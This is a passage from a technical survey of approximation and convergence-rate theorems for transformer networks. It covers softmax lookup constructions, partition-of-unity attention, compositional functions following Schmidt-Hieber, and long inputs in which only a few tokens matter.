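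Softmax finds the maximum only approximately, but with the spacing of 2, the error falls exponentially as the scores are scaled up. If the scores are t times the tokens' numbers, all tokens below the maximum together receive at most $(T-1)e^{-2t}$ of the softmax weight. For ten tokens and t = 10, this is less than two parts in 100 million. The attention weights in the theorem therefore grow only like log(1/ε).

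The codes are at least 2 apart but range up to order $h^{-(6D+2)}$. A piecewise linear function interpolating at the codes returns the coefficients, using one hidden unit per code instead of the three used by the earlier spikes. Its weights must be as large as the codes, so the feedforward weights also grow like $\varepsilon^{-(6D+2)/\beta}$. This growth is polynomial in 1/ε, as Lai and Sun wanted, but $\varepsilon^{-(6D+2)/\beta}$ is already $10^{26}$ for D = 4, β = 2 and ε = 0.01.

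Their procedure uses T attention layers, but one is enough. Once every token holds all D rounded coordinates, a single linear map can identify the cell. With ten cells per side, the rounded input (0.3, 0.7, 0.0, 0.5) becomes the integer 3705, which is unique to that cell. To give each token its own output, the positional encoding can add a different multiple of 10,000 at each position. The codes then stay below $Th^{-D}$.

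Attention here averages with equal weights and finds maxima, which hard attention can also do. It is indispensable only for bringing the coordinates together. The number of attention parameters stays bounded as ε shrinks, and the table and all the multiplications are in the feedforward parts. Lai and Sun remark that contextual mapping is one of the key reasons transformers succeed in language processing, but their theorem gives little support to this.

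### Network size and constants that grow with the dimension

For every β, Lai and Sun obtain average error ε with T attention layers and

$$N = O(\varepsilon^{-D/\beta})$$

parameters. The last feedforward part has depth of order log(1/ε) and width of order $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$. The bound on N depends on only one layer of that part being wide. Two adjacent layers of this width with a full matrix between them would already have of order $\varepsilon^{-2D/\beta}$ weights.

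A second theorem bounds the error at every point, with the same exponent. It uses the middle-value trick, which Jiao, Lai and colleagues had already applied to transformers, and so needs $3^D$ shifted copies of the network. Oddly, the bound on the weights is much larger in the theorem for average error. On the ramps, where rounding fails, the network's output can be as large as $\varepsilon^{-(7D+2)/\beta}$, so the ramps must be extremely narrow to keep the average error small, and narrow ramps require large weights. For mean squared error with D = 4, β = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the weights is of order $10^{64}$. Taking middle values discards these large outputs. Clipping the output to the range of f would also prevent them, with almost no addition to the network.

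The O-notation hides constants that depend on D. One is the number of coefficients per cell,

$$\binom{s+D}{D},$$

and the worst-case theorem multiplies it by $3^D$. The next table shows what this does to the architecture for β = 2, if the target returns d numbers for each token. The case D = 4 has two tokens with two features each, and D = 100 has ten tokens with ten features each.

| Quantity | D = 4, average error | D = 4, worst-case error | D = 100, average error | D = 100, worst-case error |
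|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the first attention layer | 35 | 2,835 | 3,131 | $1.6\times10^{51}$ |
| Length of the token vectors between blocks | 90 | 7,290 | 25,250 | $1.3\times10^{52}$ |

None of these numbers depends on ε, so the theorem treats them as constants.

Dropping the worst-case guarantee does not make D = 100 feasible, because the grid size also has a hidden constant. For β = 2, a direct estimate bounds the Taylor remainder by $C D^{3/2}h^2$, where C is the constant of the Hölder class. With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the grid needs 316 cells per side, or about $10^{250}$ cells in total. The formula $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ alone gives $10^{100}$.

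Extreme smoothness does not help much either. With D = 100 input coordinates and β = 50, the exponent D/β falls to 2, but the polynomial in each cell has about $10^{40}$ coefficients. Lai and Sun's theorems describe how the network must grow as ε shrinks with D fixed and small. For D = 100, their guarantees apply only to networks too large to build.

### Averaging with softmax weights

Shi and Liao dispense with the staircase. Choose points $c_1,\dots,c_n$, the centres, so that every x in the cube lies within distance r of at least one of them. For a sharpness κ > 0, give centre i the weight

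$$a_i(x)=\frac{\exp(-\kappa\|x-c_i\|^2)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(-\kappa\|x-c_k\|^2)}$$

and approximate f(x) by the average $\sum_i a_i(x)f(c_i)$. The weights are positive and add up to one at every x, a property that mathematicians call a partition of unity.

This already looks like softmax, except that the scores are quadratic in x, while attention computes inner products. Expanding the square gives

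$$-\kappa\|x-c_i\|^2 = -\kappa\|x\|^2 + 2\kappa\langle c_i,x\rangle - \kappa\|c_i\|^2 .$$

The term $-\kappa\|x\|^2$ is the same for every centre. It contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every term of the denominator, so it cancels. What remains is a softmax of the scores

$$2\kappa\langle c_i,x\rangle-\kappa\|c_i\|^2,$$

which are affine in x, that is, linear plus a constant.

Take one input, centres at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and κ = 32. At x = 0.3 the calculation goes as follows, with f(x) = x² as the target:

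| Centre | Score | Weight | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 0.733 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.221 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | −3.6 | 0.001 | 0.5625 |
| 1 | −12.8 | 0.0000001 | 1 |

The weighted average is 0.102, and the true value is 0.09. With κ = 320, the centre at 0.25 receives more than 99.99% of the weight, so a softmax average this sharp acts as a lookup table again and outputs 0.0625, the value at the nearest centre.

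To bound the error, Shi and Liao separate centres within 2r of x from those farther away. When β ≤ 1, the values at the near centres differ from f(x) by at most $C(2r)^\beta$, and choosing $r=(\varepsilon/4C)^{1/\beta}$ makes this at most ε/2. Each far centre has weight at most $e^{-3\kappa r^2}$, because its squared distance from x exceeds 4r² while some centre lies within r. There are n centres, so the far ones have total weight at most $n\,e^{-3\kappa r^2}$, and making this small compared with ε requires κ of order $\varepsilon^{-2/\beta}\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

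The bound holds at every point without using ramps, shifted copies or middle values. Even where the weights change quickly, the output is an average of stored values, almost all of them from nearby centres.

However, the softmax in the proof is so sharp that it hardly averages at all. For D = β = C = 1, a target bounded by 1 and ε = 0.1, the construction uses 20 centres spaced 0.05 apart and κ of about 5,900. At a point a quarter of the way from one centre to the next, the nearer centre gets more than 99.9% of the weight. Hard attention, which would put all the weight on the nearest centre, would have error at most $Cr^\beta$. Softmax makes the output continuous and matches real transformers, but the accuracy does not depend on averaging across centres.

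### A transformer whose tokens are the centres

The transformer in Shi and Liao's theorem has two blocks, no residual connections and token vectors of length D + 4. Each centre has one token, and the first token also holds the input x. The positional encodings are equally spaced points on a circle, written as sines and cosines.

The first attention layer has n + 2 heads. Head i sends the score $2\kappa\langle c_i,x\rangle-\kappa\|c_i\|^2$ and the value $f(c_i)$ from the first token to token i. The other two heads preserve the positional encodings and a marker for the first token. A small feedforward layer then removes the leakage that softmax causes in the marker and restores the encodings to their original scale. In the second attention layer, a single head compares the first token with all the others and averages the values $f(c_i)$ with the weights $a_i(x)$. The last feedforward layer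 passes the result through unchanged.

The number of parameters is exactly

$$N = 10n(D+4)+9D^2+95D+236 .$$

Since n is of order $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$, so is N, which includes every available weight. For D = 4 and ten centres per side, N is 800,760. Jiao, Lai and colleagues need 131 billion parameters for a worst-case guarantee on an equally fine grid, although their network returns an output for every token rather than a single number.

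Nevertheless, the constant in Shi and Liao's theorem is exponential in D. Their bound on the number of centres is

$$n \le D^{D/2}(8C)^{D/\beta}\,\varepsilon^{-D/\beta},$$

and for D = 100 and β = C = 1 the factor in front of $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ is about $10^{190}$. The factor $D^{D/2}$ arises because the diagonal of a cell is √D times its side, so the cells must be smaller in higher dimensions to keep every point close to a centre.

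Running this network also takes more computation than its parameter count suggests. Attention compares every pair of tokens in every head, so 10,000 centres require about $10^{12}$ scores in the first layer alone. Those scores depend only on position, so a program could compute them once and reuse them. They must also be very sharp, since neighbouring encodings are only 2π/n apart on the circle. With 10,000 tokens and a target bounded by 1, the construction scales the keys by a factor of more than 50 million. The largest weight in the whole network grows at most like $\varepsilon^{-2D/\beta}\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

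Attention does much more here than in Lai and Sun's network. The attention heads store the table, and the second layer's attention weights, which depend on x, select the entry. Each feedforward layer does only minor cleanup and has just 2D + 8 hidden units, however small ε is. The construction proves that softmax attention can do the localising itself, and a small network that Shi and Liao trained on a circle developed weights of a similar shape. The construction does not prove that attention improves the rate, since the exponent D/β is the same as before.

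The theorem also doesn't use attention to combine information from different tokens of the data, as a transformer normally does, because one token contains all of x from the start. A transformer of this kind would need longer sequences and more heads to reach a smaller error.

Shi and Liao restrict their theorem to β at most 1. Their first layer can send any affine function of x to each token, but they use this only for the scores. If token i received the tangent plane of f at $c_i$ instead of the constant $f(c_i)$, the same argument would give the rate $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ for β up to 2. The parameter count would not change, because the formula for N already includes the weights for the slopes.

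### Functions on a manifold

The centres do not have to form a grid. This matters if the inputs fill only a small part of the cube, such as a manifold, a smooth curve or surface of some lower dimension $D_0$. A circle, for instance, has $D_0=1$ whatever the dimension of the space around it. Shi and Liao place the centres on the manifold and leave the rest of the construction almost unchanged. They obtain a worst-case error of ε on the manifold with

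$$n \le 3^{D_0}D_0^{D_0/2}\,\mathrm{Vol}\,(16C)^{D_0/\beta}\,\varepsilon^{-D_0/\beta}$$

centres, where Vol is the manifold's length, area or higher-dimensional volume. The exponent now contains $D_0$ instead of D.

The smoothness of f is defined using distance along the manifold, but attention computes straight-line distance. If the manifold nearly touches itself, two points may be close in space but far apart along it. Shi and Liao exclude this with a condition on the reach, which is the largest r such that every point less than r from the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. For a circle, the reach is the radius. If two points are closer than half the reach, the distance between them along the manifold is at most twice the straight-line distance, so the earlier error bound still holds, with a larger constant, once ε is small enough.

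For a circle of radius 1/2 with β = C = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound gives about 1,500 centres. The network has roughly 91,000 parameters if the circle lies in the plane and 1.7 million if it lies in a space of dimension 100. The corresponding bound for the full cube with D = 100 is about $10^{290}$ centres. This reduction depends on the inputs lying exactly on the manifold and on the manifold having moderate volume. Even a one-dimensional manifold can have a large volume, because a curve in a high-dimensional cube can be very long.

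Shi and Labate (2026), in *Dimension-independent Approximations on Low-dimensional Manifolds using Transformers*, reach a similar result with a different method, also for β at most 1. They first apply a linear map that compresses the manifold into a lower-dimensional space while nearly preserving distances. A transformer with one head per block and token vectors of length five then processes the compressed input. The original dimension D affects only the size of the linear map, not the constant in the error bound. The exponent contains an "effective dimension" that depends on both $D_0$ and the shape of the manifold.

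Shi and Labate replace each softmax weight with max(0, score), so a negative score switches a connection off and the weights need not add up to one. The attention layer can then route and multiply exactly, whereas softmax can only approximate these operations. They accordingly describe their attention as a tractable substitute for softmax. They also present their theorem as the first for transformers on manifolds to combine such a rate with a constant free of D. The difference from Shi and Liao is smaller than this suggests, since the number of centres in the softmax construction depends on D only through the volume, and the number of parameters per centre grows only linearly with D.

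## Compositional functions

For compositional functions, the exponent improves because of how the function combines its inputs, which can lie anywhere in the cube, rather than because the inputs fill only a small part of the cube, as they do on a manifold. Schmidt-Hieber (2017) proved the central result for this class in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*. Sparse feedforward networks reach a rate that depends only on the individual steps of the composition, and under a mild condition no estimator can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Softmax transformers reach the same rate because they need only a single attention layer to simulate any feedforward network.

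### The class

A compositional function has the form

$$f = g_q\circ g_{q-1}\circ\cdots\circ g_0 ,$$

where $g_0$ acts first. Layer $g_i$ takes $n_i$ numbers and returns $n_{i+1}$, so $n_0=D$ and $n_{q+1}=1$. Each number that $g_i$ returns depends on at most $t_i$ of its inputs, through a Hölder function with smoothness $\beta_i$. All layers have bounded ranges and share one Hölder constant C. The binary tree on eight inputs has q = 2, its layers receive 8, 4 and 2 numbers, and every $t_i$ is 2.

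These layers describe the target, and the network that approximates it may have a different depth. An input can enter only near the top of the tree, because the earlier layers can pass it along with the identity map, which has derivatives of every order. The function $f$ can also be written as a composition in more than one way. For example, any Hölder function is a composition with one layer and $t_0=D$. Schmidt-Hieber's upper bound holds for every representation, so we can use the one that gives the fastest rate.

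### How errors pass from step to step

Suppose we replace each layer $g_i$ by an approximation $\tilde g_i$ whose error is at most $e_i$ at every point. Layer i then receives slightly wrong numbers $\tilde y$ instead of the correct numbers y. Adding and subtracting a term splits the error in its output:

$$g_i(y)-\tilde g_i(\tilde y) = [g_i(y)-g_i(\tilde y)] + [g_i(\tilde y)-\tilde g_i(\tilde y)].$$

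The last bracket is at most $e_i$. If $E_{i-1}$ is the largest error in the numbers that arrive, the Hölder condition bounds the other bracket, and we get

$$E_i \le C\,E_{i-1}^{\min(\beta_i,1)} + e_i .$$

The exponent never exceeds 1 because additional smoothness does not make a step shrink the errors in its input. The identity map, for example, is infinitely smooth but passes on every error unchanged.

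When every step is Lipschitz with C = 1, the errors of successive layers add up. The tree has three layers, so an error of 0.01 in every step gives a total error of at most 0.03. A lookup table that approximates one two-input step to within 0.01 needs 50 cells per side, or 2,500 stored values, so the seven steps together need 17,500. A single table for the whole function with the same total error needs 17 cells per side in eight dimensions, or about 7 billion values.

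Rough steps magnify errors much more. If a later layer contains a square root, an error of 0.0001 near zero becomes 0.01, and a second square root turns it into 0.1. The smoothness of an inner function therefore helps little if the function around it is rough, because the outer function magnifies even a small approximation error.

To measure the loss, give each component a network or table of about M cells. Its own error $e_i$ is then of order $M^{-\beta_i/t_i}$. Each later layer j raises that error to the power $\min(\beta_j,1)$, so its contribution to the final error is of order $M^{-\beta_i^*/t_i}$, with

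$$\beta_i^* = \beta_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{q}\min(\beta_j,1).$$

Schmidt-Hieber calls $\beta_i^*$ the effective smoothness of layer i. It equals $\beta_i$ if all later layers are Lipschitz or smoother.

The argument needs approximations that are accurate at every point, not just on average over the cube, because the outputs of one step may concentrate where the approximation of the next step is poor. The outputs must also stay within the domain of the next step, so Schmidt-Hieber rescales every step to the unit cube and clips the intermediate results.

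### The rate

With M cells, the squared approximation error from layer i is of order $M^{-2\beta_i^*/t_i}$, and the estimation error is roughly M/m. The two are equal at $M=m^{t_i/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)}$. The layer with the worst balance determines the result:

$$\phi_m=\max_{i=0,\dots,q} m^{-2\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)} .$$

Schmidt-Hieber proves that the empirical risk minimiser has excess risk at most a constant times $\phi_m(\log m)^3$ when the noise is Gaussian. The networks have depth of order log m, weights between −1 and 1, and a cap on the number of nonzero weights of order $m\phi_m\log m$. (Other analyses constrain the norm of the weights instead.)

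For the tree with Lipschitz steps, every $\beta_i^*$ is 1 and every $t_i$ is 2, so the exponent is 1/2, compared with 1/5 for a Lipschitz function of eight variables without this structure. A Lipschitz binary tree with 1,024 inputs also has exponent 1/2, but a larger constant. The next table shows how much the rate depends on the steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Target | Exponent of 1/m | Data needed for a tenfold cut |
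|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz function of 8 inputs, no structure | 1/5 | 100,000 times |
| Binary tree on 8 inputs, Lipschitz steps | 1/2 | 100 times |
| Binary tree on 8 inputs, steps with β = 1/2 | 1/9 | 1 billion times |
| Function of 4 inputs with β = 2, inside an outer function of one variable with β = 1/2 | 1/3 | 1,000 times |
| Sum of 8 Lipschitz functions of one input each | 2/3 | 32 times |

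In the fourth row, each function alone would have exponent 1/2. Their composition has a worse exponent because the outer function halves the effective smoothness of the inner one. In the third row, the same effect compounds through the tree, leaving the bottom layer with an effective smoothness of only 1/8.

The sum in the last row is an additive model. Its outer step depends on all eight inputs, but addition has derivatives of every order, so we can choose β large enough to make that step's contribution to the error negligible. More generally, a step with many inputs adds little error if it is smooth enough. The same argument covers products of one-variable functions and sums of a fixed number of such products.

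The composition also improves the constants, which made the earlier constructions so large. To approximate one component with t inputs, Schmidt-Hieber's network uses at most

$$141\,(t+\beta+1)^{3+t}M\,(p+6)$$

nonzero weights, where p is the number of refinement steps in its approximate multiplications. For β = 1, the factor in front of M(p + 6) is about 144,000 at t = 2 and 14 trillion at t = 8. So the exponential growth is in the number of inputs per step instead of D, but even a two-input step has a generous bound.

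The logarithms also matter. With exponent 1/2 and a million samples, $\phi_m$ is 0.001, but $(\log m)^3$ is about 2,600. The product is 2.6, which is useless for a target with values between 0 and 1. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the logarithmic factor is probably an artefact of the proof.

In the theorem, Δ is the expected gap between the training error of the fitted network and the smallest training error in the class. If Δ is larger than a constant times $\phi_m(\log m)^3$, the excess risk lies between two constant multiples of Δ. A large optimisation error therefore provably makes the predictor worse, whereas in most bounds it only weakens the guarantee. The theorem does not bound Δ for gradient descent.

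### The lower bound

Schmidt-Hieber proved that no estimator can achieve a worst-case excess risk below a constant times $\phi_m$ if the input density lies between two positive constants and C is large enough. The proof extends the argument used to derive the minimax rate for Hölder classes, which places bumps on a grid.

Let i be the layer with the slowest rate. Let all earlier layers pass their inputs through unchanged, and let each later layer j apply $u\mapsto u^{\min(\beta_j,1)}$. Layer i is a pattern of bumps of height $h^{\beta_i}$ on a grid in $t_i$ variables with cells of side h, and the later layers change this height to $h^{\beta_i^*}$. The calculation for Hölder classes then applies with $\beta_i^*$ in place of β and $t_i$ in place of D, which gives exactly the rate for layer i.

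Only layer i is unknown in this construction. A rough outer function therefore slows estimation even if the statistician knows that function exactly.

The bound also requires $t_i\le\min(n_0,\dots,n_{i-1})$ for every layer after the first, so that $t_i$ independent coordinates can reach layer $i$. Without this condition, $\phi_m$ can be too pessimistic. For example, suppose $g_0$ maps a single input $x$ to $(x, x^2)$ and $g_1$ is a Lipschitz function of two variables. The formula gives exponent 1/2 for $g_1$, but $f=g_1\circ g_0$ is a Lipschitz function of one variable, with exponent 2/3.

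Requiring accuracy at every point, rather than on average, worsens the minimax rate for a Hölder class by only a logarithmic factor, but Schmidt-Hieber notes that for some compositions the two rates differ by a power of m.

### Finding the structure from data

The estimator does not require knowledge of which inputs enter which step, because it minimises the training error over a generic class of sparse networks that includes one imitating the composition. However, choosing the depth requires upper bounds on the $t_i$ and $\beta_i$, and choosing the cap on the nonzero weights requires knowing the order of $\phi_m$.

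Many classical estimators cannot exploit the structure at all. Schmidt-Hieber's example is a target of the form

$$f(x)=h(x_1+\dots+x_D),$$

where h has smoothness β ≤ 1. A network can form the sum and then approximate h on a line, which gives exponent 2β/(2β+1). A wavelet estimator expands f in a fixed set of localised waves, one product of one-variable waves for each coefficient. For a suitable h, about $2^{jD}$ coefficients at scale $2^{-j}$ have size $2^{-j(2\beta+D)/2}$. Estimating a coefficient adds at least 1/m to the error, and omitting it adds its square. At the scale where these costs are equal, the total is

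$$2^{jD}/m = m^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D)} .$$

For β = 1 and D = 8, the wavelet exponent is 1/5 and the network's is 2/3. The network's advantage comes from choosing its features after seeing the data. Every other kind of trained network can also do this, so the comparison with wavelets is not evidence of an advantage specific to attention.

### A transformer whose attention multiplies

Gurevych, Kohler and Şahin (2021), in *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer*, study transformer classifiers under the compositional assumption. Each label Y is 0 or 1, and the unknown function is the probability η(x) that Y = 1 given X = x. The best possible classifier predicts 1 whenever η(x) exceeds 1/2. Their classifier fits a transformer to the labels by least squares and predicts 1 whenever the transformer's output exceeds 1/2.

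They assume that η follows a hierarchical composition model, defined recursively. A model of level 0 is a single input coordinate, and a model of each higher level applies a smooth function to the outputs of several models from the level below. Each function's smoothness β and number of inputs t must form a pair (β, t) from a finite list. The model has the same tree structure as before, except that functions at the same level may differ in smoothness.

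The network keeps both residual connections but replaces softmax with a variant of hard attention. For each token, a head finds the token with the highest score and multiplies that token's value vector by the score. Ordinary hard attention would return the value vector alone. The multiplication lets the heads compute polynomials exactly, whereas a ReLU network can only approximate them.

To see how, suppose we want the spline term $\max(x_1-0.5,\,0)\cdot x_2$. A spline is a piecewise polynomial, and products like this one are its building blocks. The first token serves as a workspace with some empty slots, and the network proceeds as follows:

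1. A head copies $x_1-0.5$ into the workspace. The score of each token is its own feature minus 0.5 minus a large constant B, and the token in the wanted position gets B back. That token always wins, with a score of exactly $x_1-0.5$. The value vector is a fixed unit vector, so the layer writes the score into an empty slot.
2. The feedforward layer applies ReLU to the slot.
3. Another head multiplies the slot by a running product, which starts at 1. One number acts as the query and the other as the key, so their product appears in the score. Again B is added to make the right token win, and the feedforward layer subtracts it afterwards.
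4. The network repeats the procedure for $x_2$.

With $x_1=0.8$, $x_2=0.5$ and B = 3, the last multiplication has score 3.15, and subtracting 3 leaves the correct answer 0.15.

Each head computes one spline term in its own copy of the input, and a feedforward layer takes a weighted sum of the terms. This approximates one step of the composition with error of order $H^{-\beta/t}$ for H heads. Further blocks do the same for the next step. For the tree on eight inputs with β = 2 at each step, the construction uses 35 blocks at any accuracy. Higher accuracy requires more heads, which makes the token vectors longer because each head has its own copy of the input. For eight tokens with one feature each and 1,000 heads, the vectors have 91,000 entries.

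Gurevych and colleagues obtain an excess misclassification probability of at most a constant times

$$(\log m)^3\max_{(\beta,t)} m^{-\beta/(2\beta+t)} .$$

The exponent is half the regression exponent because the proof bounds the misclassification probability by twice the root-mean-square error in η. For Lipschitz steps with two inputs, the exponent is 1/4, so improving the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data.

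This formula contains β where one would expect the effective smoothness. The theorem allows any positive β, but its proof relies on an approximation result that assumes Lipschitz steps with β ≥ 1, in which case β equals the effective smoothness. With rougher steps, the squared-error bound in the proof would decrease faster than Schmidt-Hieber's lower bound permits for regression with Gaussian noise. It seems safest to read the theorem as covering only β ≥ 1.

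Attention moves and multiplies all the numbers in this network. But in each useful step, the token with the highest score depends only on position, so the heads never select tokens by their content. The network relies on multiplication by the score, an operation that softmax attention doesn't have.

Gurevych and colleagues also compare their classifier with transformers in practice. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model with 12 blocks and 12 heads, on several text datasets. On Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative, its error was 2.92%, against 4.96% for a convolutional network and 4.56% for a baseline that counts short word sequences. For predicting the number of stars, the errors were 32.94%, 39.25% and 45.20%, in the same order. For sorting DBpedia's encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, they were 0.75%, 1.78% and 1.31%.

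These experiments show that a pretrained transformer classifies text well, but they do not test the theorem. Each dataset has only one training-set size, so the results cannot show a convergence rate, and nobody knows whether η is compositional for restaurant reviews. Gurevych and colleagues acknowledge two differences from practice: their theoretical network encodes positions differently, and it involves no pretraining or gradient descent. (Kohler and Krzyżak later analysed gradient descent for a transformer classifier.) They also incorrectly describe BERT's architecture as exactly the encoder in their theorem. BERT uses softmax attention, and their proof depends on replacing softmax.

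### Running a feedforward network inside a softmax transformer

Lai and Sun take a more general approach for softmax attention. As a step towards their local polynomials, they use one attention layer to copy all D coordinates into every token. They state this step as a lemma that, for any ReLU network with D inputs, some transformer with a single attention layer computes exactly the same function on the unit cube.

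The copying uses a positional encoding that gives each token T extra entries, with 0 at its own position and −1 everywhere else. A feedforward layer adds these entries to the token's features and applies ReLU. Features lie between 0 and 1, so adding −1 gives at most zero, which ReLU turns into zero. Each token ends up with its features in its own slots and zeros in the others. For example, two tokens with features 0.3 and 0.7 become (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.7).

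One head with zero query and key matrices then averages the tokens to get (0.15, 0.35) and multiplies by T = 2. The result, (0.3, 0.7), goes into empty slots, so the residual connection adds nothing to it. Every token now holds the whole input, and the final feedforward part can be any ReLU network. The head has size D, and there are on the order of D² extra weights, however small ε is.

Combining the lemma with Schmidt-Hieber's theorem gives rates for softmax transformers on compositional functions. What follows is a derivation from the two results. On the approximation side, a worst-case error of ε takes about

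$$\log(1/\varepsilon)\,\max_i \varepsilon^{-t_i/\beta_i^*}$$

nonzero weights. For the Lipschitz tree on eight inputs, the power of ε is −2 instead of −8.

If we freeze the embedding, the copying layer and the attention weights, and train only the last feedforward part, the transformer class contains exactly the same functions as Schmidt-Hieber's class. It therefore has the same empirical risk minimiser and the same excess risk.

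If all weights can vary, the class is larger, so we must check its metric entropy (the logarithm of its covering number). With one attention layer, Lai and Sun's estimate of Λ, the sensitivity of the output to the weights, contains the width to the power 7(L − 1) and the largest feedforward weight to the power 7L, where L is the depth of the feedforward part. If L is of order log m, and the width and weights are at most polynomial in m, the logarithm of this estimate is of order $(\log m)^2$. Choosing which weights are nonzero adds a term of order log m to the entropy for each nonzero weight. The entropy therefore exceeds the number of nonzero weights only by a power of log m, and the rate remains $\phi_m$ up to logarithmic factors.

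This derivation requires all of Schmidt-Hieber's conditions, including independent samples, Gaussian noise, a cap on the number of nonzero weights and an exact minimiser. It also requires a feedforward part with about log m layers. If each block has only one hidden layer, the computation can instead be spread across about log m blocks, with attention switched off by setting $W_O=0$. Extra hidden units must then cancel any residual connection around the feedforward layer, as they do in the work of Jiao, Lai and colleagues.

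The approximation step works for any target that a ReLU network can approximate, so it extends to other problems where researchers have used the compositional class. *Error Analysis of Neural-Network-Based Engression* (Chen, Guo and Shen, 2026) uses this class to learn whole conditional distributions. *Generalized Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements* (Li, 2026) uses it for repeated measurements of the same person or unit, and *Deep regression learning from dependent observations with minimum error entropy principle* (Kengne and Wade, 2026) uses it for time series data. All three papers analyse feedforward networks. A transformer that contains those networks has the same approximation error, but we still need the entropy check to bound its estimation error.

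### Does attention deserve any of the credit?

The approximation in this result arguably comes from the transformer's feedforward part, since attention only averages, as in the Kolmogorov–Arnold construction. The embedding is also wasteful. After the copying step, all tokens hold the same information about the input, so the last feedforward part performs the same calculation T times. With 1,000 tokens, this takes 1,000 times as much computation as a plain feedforward network needs for the same output.

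One can also shift the work in the other direction. Lai and Sun cite earlier research in which self-attention approximates the ReLU function by interpolation, so that two layers of multi-head attention can approximate any continuous function. A simple version of the idea needs just two tokens. Let one token have value x and score κx, and let a blank token have value 0 and score 0. Softmax attention returns

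$$\frac{x\,e^{\kappa x}}{1+e^{\kappa x}},$$

which is within 0.28/κ of max(x, 0) for every x. The errors pass through all later layers, so imitating a deep network this way may require a very large κ. But in principle attention can take over the nonlinear steps from the feedforward layers. A proof that some transformer reaches a rate therefore does not settle which part of the architecture is responsible for it.

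The lower bound strengthens the objection. When its condition on the $t_i$ holds, feedforward networks already achieve the best possible exponent on a compositional class, so attention cannot improve the exponent. Any advantage of attention would have to be in the constants, the amount of computation, or a different class of functions.

A different class seems the most promising, because compositional functions fix in advance which inputs each step combines. In the binary tree, the same step always combines $x_1$ and $x_2$, but which words belong together in a sentence depends on the words themselves. The compositional class handles such choices badly. For example, a step that takes two scores and two values and returns the value with the higher score is discontinuous where the scores tie, so it is not Hölder for any β. Attention with large scores can still approximate it closely away from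 ties.

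## Long inputs in which only a few tokens matter

Takakura and Suzuki obtain a useful rate even when the input is infinitely long in both directions. They assume that each output depends strongly on only a few coordinates, first at fixed positions and then at positions that change with the input. Their target function returns one output per token. It is also shift-equivariant, meaning that shifting the input by one position shifts the output by one position, so it is enough to approximate the output at position 0.

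### Smoothness that differs by coordinate

Takakura and Suzuki measure smoothness by frequency. They write f as a sum of products of sines and cosines, with one factor per coordinate, and group the terms by frequency. The group $f_s$ contains the terms with frequency about $2^{s_k}$ in coordinate k, where $s_k=0$ means that the term does not vary in that coordinate. In its simplest form, the class consists of all f with

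$$\sum_s 2^{\gamma(s)}\|f_s\|\le 1 .$$

Anisotropic smoothness uses $\gamma(s)=\max_k \beta_k s_k$, and mixed smoothness uses $\gamma(s)=\sum_k \beta_k s_k$, where $\beta_k$ is the smoothness in coordinate $k$.

A coordinate with large $\beta_k$ hardly affects the output. All the terms that vary in it have $s_k\ge1$, so together their size is at most $2^{-\beta_k}$, which is below 0.001 for $\beta_k=10$. For an error of order ε, the network can ignore every coordinate with $\beta_k$ above $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. The main assumption is that $\beta_k\ge k^a$ for some a > 0 when the coordinates are numbered in order of increasing $\beta_k$, so at most $(\log_2(1/\varepsilon))^{1/a}$ coordinates remain. For ε = 0.001, this is about ten if a = 1 and about a hundred if a = 1/2. A second assumption is that smoothness grows at least logarithmically with distance from position 0, so these coordinates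 lie within a window whose length is a power of 1/ε.

In the anisotropic case, the network needs frequencies only up to $\varepsilon^{-1/\beta_k}$ in coordinate k. Multiplying over the coordinates gives, up to powers of log(1/ε),

$$N \approx \varepsilon^{-1/\bar\beta},\qquad \frac1{\bar\beta}=\sum_k\frac1{\beta_k}.$$

If D coordinates have equal smoothness β, the sum $\sum_k 1/\beta_k$ is D/β, the usual Hölder exponent. With infinitely many coordinates and $\beta_k=k^2$, the sum is about 1.64, less than the value of 2 for two Lipschitz coordinates. The rate is useful only if the sum converges.

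Mixed smoothness is more restrictive because it requires terms that oscillate in several coordinates at once to be much smaller. Here, if only one coordinate has the smallest $\beta_k$, then $\bar\beta$ equals that $\beta_k$, and the network is about as large as for a function of one variable.

### Copying from fixed positions

A single block is enough when the important positions are fixed. As in Shi and Liao's network, the positional encoding places the positions on a circle, with position j at (cos jφ, sin jφ). A head's query matrix rotates this point by a fixed angle, so the token a fixed number of places away gets the highest score. With five positions and a score of 10 for the wanted token, its two neighbours score 3.1, and the wanted token receives 99.8% of the weight. With 2,001 positions, giving the wanted token the same weight requires a score of about 1.4 million.

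Each attention head copies one important coordinate, and the feedforward part, which contains nearly all of the N parameters, approximates f from these few coordinates. Attention therefore reduces an infinite-dimensional problem to a low-dimensional one. But a convolution can also copy from fixed distances, and Takakura and Suzuki note that convolutional networks reach the same rate.

### Important positions that change with the input

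Inserting a meaningless word into a sentence shifts the position of every important word that follows. To model this, Takakura and Suzuki introduce a second class of functions, called piecewise smooth. An importance function gives each token a number between −1 and 1. The target function sorts the 2V + 1 tokens nearest to the output position by importance and applies a function from the first class to the sorted list. The smoothness $\beta_k$ is now assigned to a rank in this list instead of a position in the input, so the most important token can have a large effect wherever it appears.

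The target may jump when two tokens swap ranks, so Takakura and Suzuki assume that the importance of the token ranked k exceeds that of the next token by at least a constant times a fixed negative power of k. This is a strong assumption because it rules out ties, and if the importance function is continuous, two tokens cannot swap ranks along a path of inputs without tying on the way. The possible inputs must then fall into separate regions with gaps between them, which excludes data that fill the whole cube.

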